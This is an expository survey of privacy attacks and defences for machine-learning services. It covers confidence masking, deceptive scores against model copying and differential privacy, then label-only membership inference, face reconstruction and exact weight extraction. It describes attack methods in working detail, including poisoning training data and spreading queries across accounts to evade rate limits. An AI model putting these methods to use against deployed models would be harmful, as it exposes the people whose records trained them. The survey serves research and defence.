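Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on location histories, hospital stays and tissue images. Without it, the attacks classified between 65% and 81% of the location records correctly. A distortion of about 0.8 reduced the accuracy of all of them to that of random guessing, including one trained on noisy vectors and one that rounded the scores first. But MemGuard leaves every label unchanged, and attacks that use only labels later defeated it.

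### Purifier: imitating the scores of new records

*Purifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rewrites every confidence vector to look as if it came from a record outside the classifier's training data. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the vector into a few numbers, adds noise to them and rebuilds the vector using the predicted label. The network trains only on scores for records the classifier was not trained on, so it learns to produce only the patterns in those scores. Its training also penalises changes to the predicted label.

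This still leaves a difference in the labels, because the model is right more often on its training data. Purifier closes that gap by deliberately giving wrong answers. It picks a fixed share of the training records, equal to

$$\frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{\text{training accuracy}}$$

and returns the second most likely label for each of them. On a face-recognition model with 100% training accuracy and 77.68% test accuracy, that means 22% of the training records. To recognise these records later, the service stores their original confidence vectors and looks for close matches.

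On the face model, the defence cut the accuracy of a strong membership attack from 69.34% to 51.56%, while the model's own accuracy on new faces fell only from 77.68% to 77.52%. It also made reconstructions of the input about four times less accurate. One label-only attack still worked to some extent, though its AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.62.

Purifier deliberately changes the predicted label for some of the records used to train the model, so it is not strictly confidence masking. Accuracy on the training records fell from 100% to 77.58%. If a hospital used Purifier on a diagnostic model, some of the patients whose records helped train the model would get a wrong answer.

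### Scores that spoil a copy

An attacker who copies a neural network usually trains the copy to reproduce the scores the network returns. Misleading scores can therefore produce a bad copy even if most of the labels are right.

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, replace each score $y_j$ with

$$\hat y_j = \alpha\left(y_j - \beta\left(S(\gamma S^{-1}(y_j)) - \tfrac12\right)\right), \qquad S(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

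Here α rescales the scores to sum to 1, β sets the strength of the distortion and γ sets its shape. Before rescaling, the formula lowers scores above 0.5 and raises those below it. Two different true scores can give the same altered score, so an attacker can't simply run the formula backwards.

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, the score for dog in our example falls from 0.76 to 0.27. Ship, previously the least likely of the ten classes, rises to second place with 0.10, ahead of cat with 0.09. The label is still right, but the scores would mislead a user who wanted to know the main alternative to "dog".

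Tests showed similar damage. On handwritten digits, the average error per score was 0.17. If a model were certain of each digit and the service gave all ten digits equal scores, the average error would be 0.18, so users can have learned little from the altered scores beyond the label. On CIFAR-10, the defended model also labelled 15% of pictures differently from the original model, although its accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%.

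The defence reduced the accuracy of copies made from 19,200 queries to 68% on the digits and 36% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who ignored the scores and trained on the labels did much better, and their CIFAR-10 copy agreed with the original on 78% of pictures. This took 19,200 queries, compared with 4,800 for an attacker with undistorted scores. On the digits, training on labels alone required about 64 times as many samples.

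Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, choose the distortion that most harms the attacker's training. A network learns by repeatedly shifting its weights in the direction that reduces its error, and each reply from the service affects that direction for the attacker's network. The service uses a stand-in for that network to find the class that, if reported with certainty, would turn the direction furthest from the one the true scores would give. It then returns a mixture of the true scores and that false answer, within a limit on the total distortion.

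Suppose the most harmful class for the dog picture is ship. With a distortion limit of 0.5, the service can give the false answer a 25% weight in the mix and return dog 0.57 and ship 0.25. Once the limit exceeds about 0.87, ship can score higher than dog, in which case the user gets a wrong label.

On handwritten digits, this defence reduced the accuracy of a copy made with 50,000 queries from 99.1% to 69.8%, while lowering accuracy for honest users by less than one percentage point. On a model that recognises 200 bird species, it reduced the copy's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9%, while lowering accuracy for honest users by two percentage points.

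Orekondy and colleagues also tested a version that never changes the label. It worked well against attackers who trained on the scores, but those who used only the top label could in some cases train a copy as accurate as one made from an undefended model. When the defence was free to change labels, training on only the top label still left the attacker's CIFAR-10 copy nine points worse. Most of the protection against these label-only attackers therefore came from giving some users wrong answers. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaced the approximate search for the best distortion with a provably optimal one.

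*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) describes a defence that gives wrong answers mainly to suspicious queries. Attackers often lack realistic data and send unrelated pictures, for which the model's top score tends to be low. If the top score is below a threshold τ, the service switches to a second network trained to give wrong answers. The dog picture, with a top score of 0.76, gets its true scores if τ is 0.7 and false ones if τ is 0.8.

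On a model that recognises 17 kinds of flower, adaptive misinformation cut the copy's accuracy to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% for prediction poisoning with the same loss of accuracy for honest users. That loss was large, from 98.2% to about 91%. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) measured the loss on CIFAR-10, where raising the threshold lowered the protected model's accuracy from 91.56% to 91.23%, then to 89.10% and finally to 85.14%.

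The errors affect honest users who send unusual or difficult inputs. Kariyappa and Qureshi note that unusual inputs are normally detected to flag cases that may need human attention. Their defence detects the same cases but answers them wrongly. They also suggest adjusting the scores so that attackers can't tell true replies from false ones, which would remove the warning for honest users too. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) attributes the loss of accuracy to these false alarms. Its defence keeps the confidence threshold but distorts the model's own scores instead of using a second network.

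### What a privacy guarantee covers

MemGuard guarantees that the label stays the same and that the average distortion of the scores stays within a budget. It doesn't guarantee privacy, which was only tested in experiments with particular attacks. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits what an attacker can learn about a training record, whatever method they use.

If one record can change a model's logits by at most Δ in total, adding Laplace noise of scale b to each logit makes each reply differentially private with ε = Δ/b. If Δ and b are both 2, ε is 1, and one record can make any reply at most 2.7 times more likely. If the defender doesn't know Δ, they can't guarantee any level of privacy, even if the noise stops every attack they try.

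The protection also weakens with each query, because the values of ε add up. Ten replies with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of up to 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000. If the noise is added during training instead, ε doesn't grow with the number of queries.

Differential privacy protects individual training records but not other secrets. Shokri and colleagues point out that if a model learns a link between visible traits and a genetic disease, anyone can apply that link to people who were never in the data. It also isn't meant to stop model copying. When Orekondy and colleagues tried DP-SGD against model extraction, it reduced accuracy for honest users far more than prediction poisoning did for similar protection.

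### Designs from 2025 and 2026

*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* studies models that check chatbot conversations for signs of danger or distress. Their training data can include people's accounts of self-harm, so revealing that a conversation was part of that data is a serious breach. The attacker compares the target model's score for the true label with the score from a reference model that didn't train on the same data. If the target gives 0.95 and the reference gives 0.55, the target has probably memorised the conversation. If both give nearly 0.99, the conversation is easy to classify.

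The attack therefore concentrates on conversations that are difficult for an independent classifier. Against a classifier that detects users in need of emotional support, the attack identified 19% of the training conversations labelled as showing distress, while wrongly flagging 5% of conversations from outside the training data. That was 3.5 times as many as the standard attack found.

Laplace noise on the logits reduced the leak, but it can also change the classifier's decision. Suppose the logit for "distress" is 1.5 higher than the logit for "safe", giving "distress" a score of 0.82. Noise of scale 0.5 on both logits would reverse the decision about 6% of the time, and noise of scale 1 about 20%. The conversations most exposed to the attack lie near the decision boundary, where noise is most likely to make the classifier miss distress it would otherwise have detected.

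*PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) protects the data in a query. Two organisations, such as a bank and an insurer, may hold different facts about the same customers and run a joint model without showing each other their data. One of them can still use the model's confidence scores to reconstruct the other's facts about a customer. Training with differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because those facts are in the query rather than the training data.

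PRIVEE multiplies each score by a random factor while keeping the scores in the same order. In its simplest form, the released number is

$$p_j = c_j(1 + \sigma u_j)$$

where $c_j$ is the true score and σ sets the strength. With ten classes, the method draws $u_j$ from between 0.9 and 1 for the highest score, between 0.8 and 0.9 for the next, and so on down. Larger scores always get larger factors, so the order can't change.

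With σ = 10 and $u_j$ = 0.95, the dog score of 0.76 becomes 8.0. But an attacker who knows σ knows that the factor for the top class is between 10 and 11, so the true score is between 0.73 and 0.80. Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can calculate such ranges and that PRIVEE does not provide differential privacy. PRIVEE also draws new random factors for every reply, so an attacker can narrow the range further by repeating a query. The researchers derive a limit on the number of repeated queries to keep this risk low.

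In their tests, PRIVEE made reconstructions up to 30 times less accurate than the best competing defence. This advantage could be much smaller against an attacker who first divided out the approximate factors. Among the competing defences tested on handwritten digits, rounding to one decimal had almost no effect on reconstruction in a test with five participants, while differentially private noise with ε = 0.5 cut the model's accuracy by 64 points.

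*Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* tests a defence that hides the largest logit and adds Gaussian noise to the returned numbers. Hiding the logit alone gave little protection. Adding strong noise cut the attack's accuracy against CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, from 99.6% to 57.8%. The labels stay the same, but a developer with 500 flagged functions can no longer rely on the returned numbers to decide which to check first.

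### What users and auditors lose

A service that returns only a label has already chosen the threshold, and its choice may not suit the user. Suppose a missed fraud costs a bank €500 and a manual check costs €5. The bank should check any payment with more than a 1% chance of fraud. A model that returns "fraud" only above 50% would let through a payment with a 20% chance of fraud and an expected loss of €100.

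The same problem arises when users want to hand uncertain cases to a person. A clinic might send a scan to a specialist whenever the model's top score is below 0.7. In the MemGuard example, a score of 0.76 becomes 0.50, so the specialist gets a case that the clinic meant to handle automatically. Preserving the order of the classes doesn't solve this, because the clinic needs to compare scores between patients. If "benign" scores higher than "malignant" for all 200 patients, the clinic can't use that order to identify the 20 who need a second look.

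Distorted scores also prevent users from checking a model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with a score of 0.8 are correct. An outsider can test this by comparing the model's replies with the true answers, but if the owner has altered the scores, the test measures the defence as well as the model. A user with enough labelled examples could measure how often predictions with each altered score are correct and adjust the scores to match, but many customers pay for a model because they lack such data.

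Masking the scores deprives auditors of evidence that the labels don't contain. Suppose a lending model gives equally qualified applicants from two groups average approval scores of 0.70 and 0.60. If every score is above 0.5, all the applicants get the same label, and the labels don't show the difference. Masking also makes privacy audits harder. Shokri and colleagues proposed using their attack to measure how much a model reveals about its training data, but an auditor who sees only masked scores may find little leakage in a model that has memorised a great deal.

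## Attacks that need only the label, 2017 to 2026

Because MemGuard never changes the label, it can't hinder an attacker who ignores the scores. This seemed a minor weakness until 2020, because the only published membership attack that used labels alone just checked whether the label was correct. The stronger attacks that followed used a method from evasion research that measures an input's distance from the decision boundary using only the model's labels.

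### Finding the nearest point where the label changes

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, an evasion attack that uses no scores and looks for the smallest change that flips a picture's label. To attack a picture of a dog, it starts from a picture that the model labels as something else. At each step it makes a small random sideways move, then a small move towards the dog picture, and keeps the result only if the model still doesn't label it "dog". The picture moves along the boundary between "dog" and other labels, gradually approaching the original.

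*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) wastes fewer queries than attacks that move at random, because it estimates which way to move. It first uses a binary search between the current picture and the original to find a picture on the boundary, then sends the model slightly altered copies of that picture. The model labels some of them "dog" and others not, and comparing the two groups gives an estimate of the direction that leads straight across the boundary. The attack takes a step in that direction, searches back to the boundary and repeats.

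The logistic regression from the 2016 extraction example, with w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5, illustrates the search. An attacker who wants the distance from (1, 0) to the boundary can start from (−1, 0), which has the other label. A binary search along the line between the two points finds a crossing at (−0.25, 0), which is 1.25 away from (1, 0). Moving along the boundary from there reduces the distance to 1.118 at (0, 0.5), the closest boundary point.

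### Why distance can replace the score

For logistic regression, this distance carries the same information as the confidence score. The label changes where w · x + β = 0, and the shortest route there runs parallel to w. Moving a distance t along that route lowers w · x + β by t‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. An input with a positive label therefore reaches the boundary at

$$t = \frac{w \cdot x + \beta}{\|w\|} = \frac{1}{\|w\|}\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}$$

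Since ‖w‖ is the same for every input, a greater distance means a higher score. In the example, (1, 0) has a distance of 1.118 and a score of 0.924, while (0, 0) has a distance of 0.224 and a score of 0.622. An attacker who flags every record more than 0.98 from the boundary gets the same list as one who flags every record with a score above 0.9.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula doesn't hold exactly for them. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues reasoned that the relationship should still roughly hold, because a network is close to linear near real data, and then tested this.

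### The gap baseline and how to beat it

Their baseline was the simple check on whether the label is right, which comes from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. It calls a record a member if the model labels it correctly. If half the tested records are members, the check is right about a share acc_train of the members and a share 1 − acc_test of the others, so its accuracy is

$$\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}} + (1 - \text{acc}_{\text{test}})}{2} = \frac12 + \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}}}{2}$$

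This is why it is called the gap attack. Against the Google-trained shopping model, which has a gap of 34 points, it would be 67% accurate. To do better, a label-only attacker has to send more than one query about each record.

One way to infer membership from labels alone is to send altered copies of a picture. Rotating it slightly in each direction takes three queries, counting the original, and shifting it by a total of d pixels takes 4d + 1. The attacker uses a shadow model to train a small network to recognise which patterns of right and wrong labels indicate a member. With well-chosen rotations or shifts, this method beat the gap attack by three to four percentage points on CIFAR-10.

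The boundary-distance attack runs HopSkipJump on each record, using about 2,500 queries, and flags the record if its distance from the decision boundary exceeds a threshold. Records that the model mislabels get a distance of zero.

To use fewer queries, the attacker can instead add random noise to the record many times and count how often the label stays the same. If the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of 1, the logistic regression above gives the same label for (1, 0) 87% of the time and for (0, 0) only 59% of the time. For yes-or-no features, the attacker flips each one with a small probability. On CIFAR-10, the noise attack did better than the other label-only attacks when the budget was under 300 queries per record. The boundary search did better with larger budgets and, at about 2,500 queries, matched the best attack that used scores.

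On a CIFAR-100 classifier, which sorts pictures into 100 classes, the gap attack classified 83.5% of records correctly, the boundary-distance attack 88.0% and the score attack 88.1%. Combining boundary distances with shifted copies reached 89.2%. In the CIFAR-10 tests, this combined attack used about 12,500 queries per record.

### How MemGuard failed

Choquette-Choo and colleagues then added the strongest version of MemGuard, with no limit on how far it could change the scores. The table gives the percentage of records that each attack classified correctly. The label-only attack is the boundary search for handwritten digits. For the other datasets, it is the noise attack with 10,000 queries per record.

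| Data | Gap attack | Score attack | Label-only attack | Score attack, with MemGuard | Label-only attack, with MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9 | 84.0 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| Shopping records | 67.1 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 50.0 | 87.4 |
| Location histories | 72.1 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 50.0 | 89.2 |
| Census records (Adult) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 53.2 | 55.7 | 57.8 | 50.0 | 57.8 |

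MemGuard reduced the score attack to guessing on every dataset but had no effect on the label-only attacks. On Adult, the label-only attacks did no better than the gap baseline, though using scores had improved on that baseline by only 1.2 points.

With MemGuard on, the score attack does worse than the gap attack, which only checks whether the predicted label is right and is open to any attacker. The attackers had tuned their score attacks on models without MemGuard and kept interpreting the scores the same way after MemGuard changed them. Choquette-Choo and colleagues, who coined the term confidence masking, proposed using the gap attack as a test for it. If a defence pushes a score attack well below the gap baseline, it has defeated that particular attack without removing the leak.

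The pattern was similar for adversarial regularisation, a 2018 defence that trains the model alongside a simulated attacker and penalises it when the attacker succeeds. The score attack fell to within three points of guessing, while the label-only attacks still did significantly better. The defence did limit the label-only attacks, keeping them within three points of the gap attack.

Their experiments also showed that a common remedy for overfitting can strengthen one of the attacks. Developers often train on shifted copies of each picture so that the model learns general features. Adding copies shifted by up to five pixels raised a small CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on new pictures from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the score and boundary attacks. But it strengthened the attack that sends shifted copies, because the model had learned those copies too. That attack did better against this model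 than the score attack had done against the model trained without them.

### Attackers with less data or fewer queries

The boundary-distance attack needs a threshold, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues set with a shadow model trained on similar data. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, set it without such data. Their attacker generates pictures of random pixels, which can't be in the training set, measures how far each one lies from the boundary, and chooses a threshold from the range of these distances. With 100 random pictures, any threshold between the 30th and 80th percentile of these distances worked about equally well.

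In the most overfitted CIFAR-10 model tested, training pictures were an average of 1.08 from the decision boundary, compared with 0.11 for other pictures. On another CIFAR-10 model, the MemGuard defence cut the AUC of an attack that used confidence scores from 0.87 to 0.52, but the AUC of the boundary attack stayed at 0.87.

Li and Zhang also described a transfer attack, in which the attacker never sends the record being tested to the target. The attacker has the target label a separate collection of pictures, trains a copy on those labels, and checks the copy's score for the record. This works to some extent even though the copy was not trained on the record, because the copy reproduces some of the target's behaviour around the target's training data. On the most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, the transfer attack had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the gap attack.

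*Sampling Attacks* (Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020) describes an attack that approximates confidence scores from labels alone. The attacker queries the model with many noisy copies of a record and uses the share of replies for each class as its score. If the model labels 83 of 100 noisy copies of a dog picture "dog", 12 "cat" and 5 "horse", the attacker gets approximate scores of 0.83, 0.12 and 0.05, and can use them in an ordinary score-based attack.

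Sending thousands of queries per record becomes burdensome for an attacker with many people to check. *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) copies the model once and runs the boundary search on the copy, which needs no further queries to the target. The attacker starts with a set of similar records, about a tenth the size of the training set, and creates variations by flipping features at random. From these, the method picks a varied selection of records that the current copy classifies with low confidence, favouring those close to earlier records where the outputs of the copy and the target differed most. The target labels the selected records, the attacker retrains the copy, and the cycle repeats.

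| Target | Queries to make the copy | Attack accuracy on the copy | Attack accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location histories | 10,000 | 78.3% | 88.7% |
| Location histories | 100,000 | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Shopping records | 100,000 | 68.0% | 84.9% |
| Shopping records | 1,000,000 | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Texas hospital stays | 1,000,000 | 76.6% | 81.0% |

The copy takes a million queries, which would cover only 100 records in a direct attack that needs 10,000 queries per record. Checking all 10,000 shopping records in the training set directly would take 100 million queries, so the copy reduces the total by 99%. Compared with a boundary search that needs 2,500 queries per record, the reduction would be 96%, and the copy would take fewer queries for any attack on more than 400 records. An attacker interested in one person would need fewer queries to attack the target directly.

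Oksuz and colleagues deliberately overfitted their target models, which correctly classified nearly all of their training records and 54% to 66% of new ones. The paper also states the reverse of the membership rule used in the 2021 attacks, counting records near the decision boundary as members. This is probably an error in the write-up, because the experiments used a standard software library for label-only attacks.

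### Reconstructing a face from labels

Distance from the boundary can also guide model inversion. The 2015 attack on face recognition worked by raising the model's score for a person's name. An attacker who sees only names can instead look for a face that keeps its label under larger and larger changes.

Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) reconstructed faces using only a model's labels in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*. Their attacker uses a generator, a network trained on public photographs that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic face. Once the model labels a generated face with the target's name, the attacker tries other faces at a fixed distance from it, in many random directions. The faces that get a different name show roughly where the boundary between the target's name and other names lies, and the attacker moves away from it. When all the faces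 at that distance keep the target's name, the attacker increases the distance and repeats the process.

The search ends deep inside the region that the model assigns to that person, where the confidence score would usually be high too. Rounding or hiding the scores does not affect the search. Much of the image's realism comes from the generator, so a convincing face does not by itself show that the attack has recovered what the person looks like.

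### Why average accuracy misleads

The models attacked in 2021 were easy targets. A gap attack that is right 83.5% of the time implies a 67-point difference between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data, and few companies would deploy such a model. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used small training sets to match earlier studies, and their attacks weakened as the sets grew. They aimed to show that labels are enough wherever score attacks succeed. They also attacked a CIFAR-10 model with 96% accuracy on new pictures, and the label-only attacks again did about as well as the score attack. This result supports the comparison between scores and labels, but average accuracy doesn't show whether an attacker can be sure about any individual.

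*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes two imaginary attacks that have the same average accuracy, though only the first harms anybody. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about each user.

They then examined a real attack, which flags records with a low loss, on a CIFAR-10 model that classified 92% of new pictures correctly. The attack's average accuracy was 60%. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, all were non-members. The attack was good at recognising pictures that the model had not trained on, which reveals little about anyone.

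Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of members that an attack correctly flags (the true-positive rate) when the share of non-members that it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate) is fixed at a very low level. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack found no members. The gap attack can't be adjusted to such a rate because it flags every record that the model labels correctly, so its false-positive rate equals the model's accuracy on new data, which is 92% in this case.

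Low rates matter because most people an attacker asks about are not in the training data. If a share p of the candidates are members, the share of flagged records that really are members is

$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the two rates. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, apply this to the 2016 shadow-model attack on CIFAR-100. It had a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. When half the candidates are members, 97% of the flagged records are members too. When a tenth are, the figure falls to 78%.

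Carlini and colleagues designed an attack called LiRA to work well at low false-positive rates. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the record and some without, and fits a bell curve to the record's losses in each group. The attacker then checks which curve better fits the target model's loss on that record. Each record gets its own comparison, so the attacker doesn't mistake an easy picture for a memorised one. LiRA needs confidence scores, and Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks could also work well at low false-positive rates.

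### Label-only attacks at low false-positive rates

*Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) found that the 2021 attacks nearly fail. At a false-positive rate of 1%, flagging records at random would identify 1% of members, while flagging them by boundary distance identified between 1.1% and 3.6% on three image collections. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, using boundary distance was worse than flagging at random. These figures favour the attacks, because the researchers measured the distances with the model's weights instead of estimating them from labels.

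One reason is that the same threshold applies to every record. A clear photograph of a ship may lie far from the boundary whether or not the model trained on it, so raising the threshold doesn't remove the false positives. The measured distances can also be wrong. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the usual form of HopSkipJump missed the shortest distance for more than half of the records, because the result depends heavily on the random starting picture. The paper's version tries every other class as a target, then uses the nearest, and compares a record's distance with those of neighbouring points.

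*Chameleon* avoids the problem by adding a few copies of the record, with a wrong label, to the training data. The model learns the wrong label unless the real record is also present, in which case the correct label tends to outweigh the false ones. After training, the attacker queries 64 slightly altered versions of the record and counts the wrong answers.

The number of copies must be chosen for each record, because too many make the model misclassify the record whether or not it was in the training data. Adding an earlier method's fixed number of copies to the boundary attack reduced its true-positive rate to zero. *Chameleon* uses shadow models to choose the number, which averaged 1.4 per record on CIFAR-10. The poisoning lowered the model's accuracy by less than two percentage points. But the attacker must be able to contribute to the training data, which is plausible when the data comes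 from the web or from volunteers and much less plausible when it comes from a hospital's own records.

*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to infer whether a model was trained on a particular picture without poisoning or repeated queries. The attacker trains several models on similar data that excludes the picture and splits them into two groups. The attacker uses the first group to find a change to the picture that should cause a mistake, and the second to check when the change is just big enough to fool a model that hasn't seen the picture. The attacker then sends the altered picture to the target once. If the target still gives the right label, it was probably trained on the original.

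On CIFAR-100, *OSLO* found 18.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 6.7% at a rate of 0.1%. Earlier label-only attacks found at most 2.7% at the 1% rate. When Peng and colleagues set the boundary attack to flag 4.4% of the CIFAR-10 pictures as members, 39% of those it flagged were non-members, compared with 10% for *OSLO*. The MemGuard defence was again ineffective.

The next table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10. *Chameleon* and *OSLO* used the same kind of network, trained on 25,000 pictures, but in separate experiments, so small differences between their results mean little.

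| Attack | What the attacker needs | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance | Labels | About 1% |
| *OSLO* | One label and similar data | 9% to 10% |
| LiRA | Scores and similar data | 16.2% |
| *Chameleon* | Labels, similar data and poisoning | 22.8% |
| LiRA with poisoning | Scores, similar data and poisoning | 91.4% |

By this measure, hiding the scores protects more people than the 2021 accuracies suggest. It removed almost all of the reliable leakage under that year's label-only attacks. Using only labels, *OSLO* has since recovered more than half of what LiRA gets from the scores. Attackers who can poison the training data still find about four times as many members with scores as without.

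A 1% false-positive rate is also not very strict. If a tenth of the candidates are members, 68% of the records flagged at that rate in the *OSLO* result on CIFAR-100 would be members, compared with 88% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For the boundary attack's best result, a true-positive rate of 3.6% on CIFAR-100, the share would be 29% at the 1% false-positive rate.

### Limiting the number of queries

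The boundary search sends thousands of variations on one record, which costs money and could alert the service. If the service limits the attacker to one query per minute, 2,500 queries take about 42 hours and reveal information about only one person. Honest customers still get confidence scores under such a limit, so it is an attractive alternative to hiding them.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubted that limiting queries would stop these attacks, because an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. At about $0.10 per 1,000 queries, an attack that uses 2,500 queries per record costs about 25 cents per record. With fewer than 100 queries, their attacks still beat the gap baseline by four points. Li and Zhang measured an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100 after 131 queries, though only on their most overfitted models.

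Later attacks have made the query limit less relevant. *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* measures the distance towards one fixed point instead of searching in every direction, and reports good results with fewer than 100 queries. *You Only Query Once* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number to one, although Peng and colleagues point out that this attack has no setting for accepting more missed members in exchange for fewer false alarms. *OSLO* has such a setting and also sends a single query, so no query limit that allows normal use can stop it.

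Rate limits still hinder attackers who copy the model first. At one query per minute, the million queries that *LoMime* needed for the shopping model would take almost two years from a single account. But the queries would cost only $100 at the price above, and an attacker could split them among many accounts, so the defence depends on the service's ability to recognise accounts that belong together.

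### Private training and strong regularisation

Changing how a model is trained can reduce how much it leaks. Of the defences that Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested, only differentially private training and a strong penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) consistently lowered the success of label-only attacks. With most of the others, even the gap attack's success rate stayed at 60% or more. The same two defences also protected outliers, the unusual records that models are most likely to memorise.

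Differential privacy limits exactly what the low-false-positive measure records. Whatever an attacker does with the replies, the definition implies that

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% can find at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 4 the limit is 55%, so the guarantee alone is weak. In practice the protection can be much stronger. When Chaudhari and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with ε = 4, *Chameleon* found no members at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the model's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 49.4%. Even with ε = 100, which guarantees almost nothing, the share of members found fell from 22.6% to 6.1%.

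Differentially private training loses less accuracy when the owner starts from a model trained on public data and uses the private data only to adapt it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used differential privacy to adapt a network trained on CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. This gave the best balance of privacy and accuracy in their tests, with minimal loss of accuracy. Without the public data, private training matched the accuracy of an undefended model only when ε was above 100.

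A penalty on large weights does not guarantee protection, and penalties strong enough to stop the attacks in the 2021 studies made the models noticeably less accurate. A milder penalty can improve both accuracy and privacy when a model is badly overfitted. In the *LoMime* tests on location histories, it raised the model's accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6% and lowered the attack's AUC from 0.89 to 0.83. Differentially private training with ε = 20 lowered the AUC further, to 0.76, and reduced accuracy by less than one point.

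Jebreel and colleagues argue that membership inference is too weak a threat to justify such losses, especially in medicine, where a drop of one point can matter. They reviewed 61 combinations of attack and dataset, mostly from attacks that use scores. Of the 37 for which they could measure overfitting, 27 had a gap of more than ten points between training and test accuracy. No attack met all of their conditions, which were a model without heavy overfitting, competitive accuracy, reliable results and a reasonable amount of computation. The last condition is the most debatable, since they rate any attack that trains two or more extra models as computationally demanding, and many attackers could train dozens of small networks on hospital records.

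They add that if a training set covers only part of a population, a matching record could belong to someone else, and if it covers everyone, membership is not secret. This argument is strongest when the attacker knows only a few common facts about a person. The Texas hospital data has 6,170 features per record, and two patients are unlikely to share them all, though an attacker who already knows that much about a patient may have little left to learn. The argument is weaker when membership itself is sensitive, as with a model trained only on patients of an addiction clinic.

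## Recovering a network's weights from labels alone, 2020 to 2026

An attacker who trains a copy on a model's labels, as Tramèr and colleagues did in 2016, gets a network that agrees with the original on most inputs. Since 2020, cryptographers have tried to make functionally equivalent copies by recovering the weights. An attacker who succeeds has white-box access and can calculate the outputs the owner withheld.

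The problem interests cryptographers because it resembles breaking a cipher. The weights act as the secret key, and the attacker chooses inputs and studies the outputs. Unlike ciphers, which are designed to withstand such attacks, neural networks are usually trained only to be accurate.

The early attacks needed the model's logits. Chen, Dong and colleagues noted in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) that four of the papers presenting these attacks described returning only labels as a defence.

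### Why exact extraction seemed to need raw outputs

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted inputs and bias add up to a positive number, and off otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function, so its logits change at a constant rate as the input moves along a straight line. When a neuron switches, the rate changes. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used these changes to recover the weights.

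Suppose a classifier has two input features, and its logit for dog exceeds its logit for cat by

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - 2 - \tfrac12 \max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2 - 4)$$

The last term comes from a neuron with weights 2 and 1 and a bias of −4. It switches on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 4. The rest comes from other neurons, which don't switch in this area. The label is "dog" when g is positive and "cat" when it is negative. An attacker tries small steps around the point (1.5, 1), which lies on the switching line:

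| Feature changed | g one step (0.1) below | g at (1.5, 1) | g one step (0.1) above | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.10 | cat, cat, cat |
| x₂ | −1.10 | −1.00 | −0.95 | cat, cat, cat |

As x₁ increases, g stays level and then falls by 0.10. As x₂ increases, g rises by 0.10 and then by only 0.05. The change per step therefore shifts by 0.10 for x₁ and by 0.05 for x₂, so the neuron's first weight is twice the size of its second. When both features change together, the change per step shifts by 0.15, the sum of the two, so the weights have the same sign. Since the neuron switches at (1.5, 1), the attacker knows that the switching line is 2x₁ + x₂ = 4.

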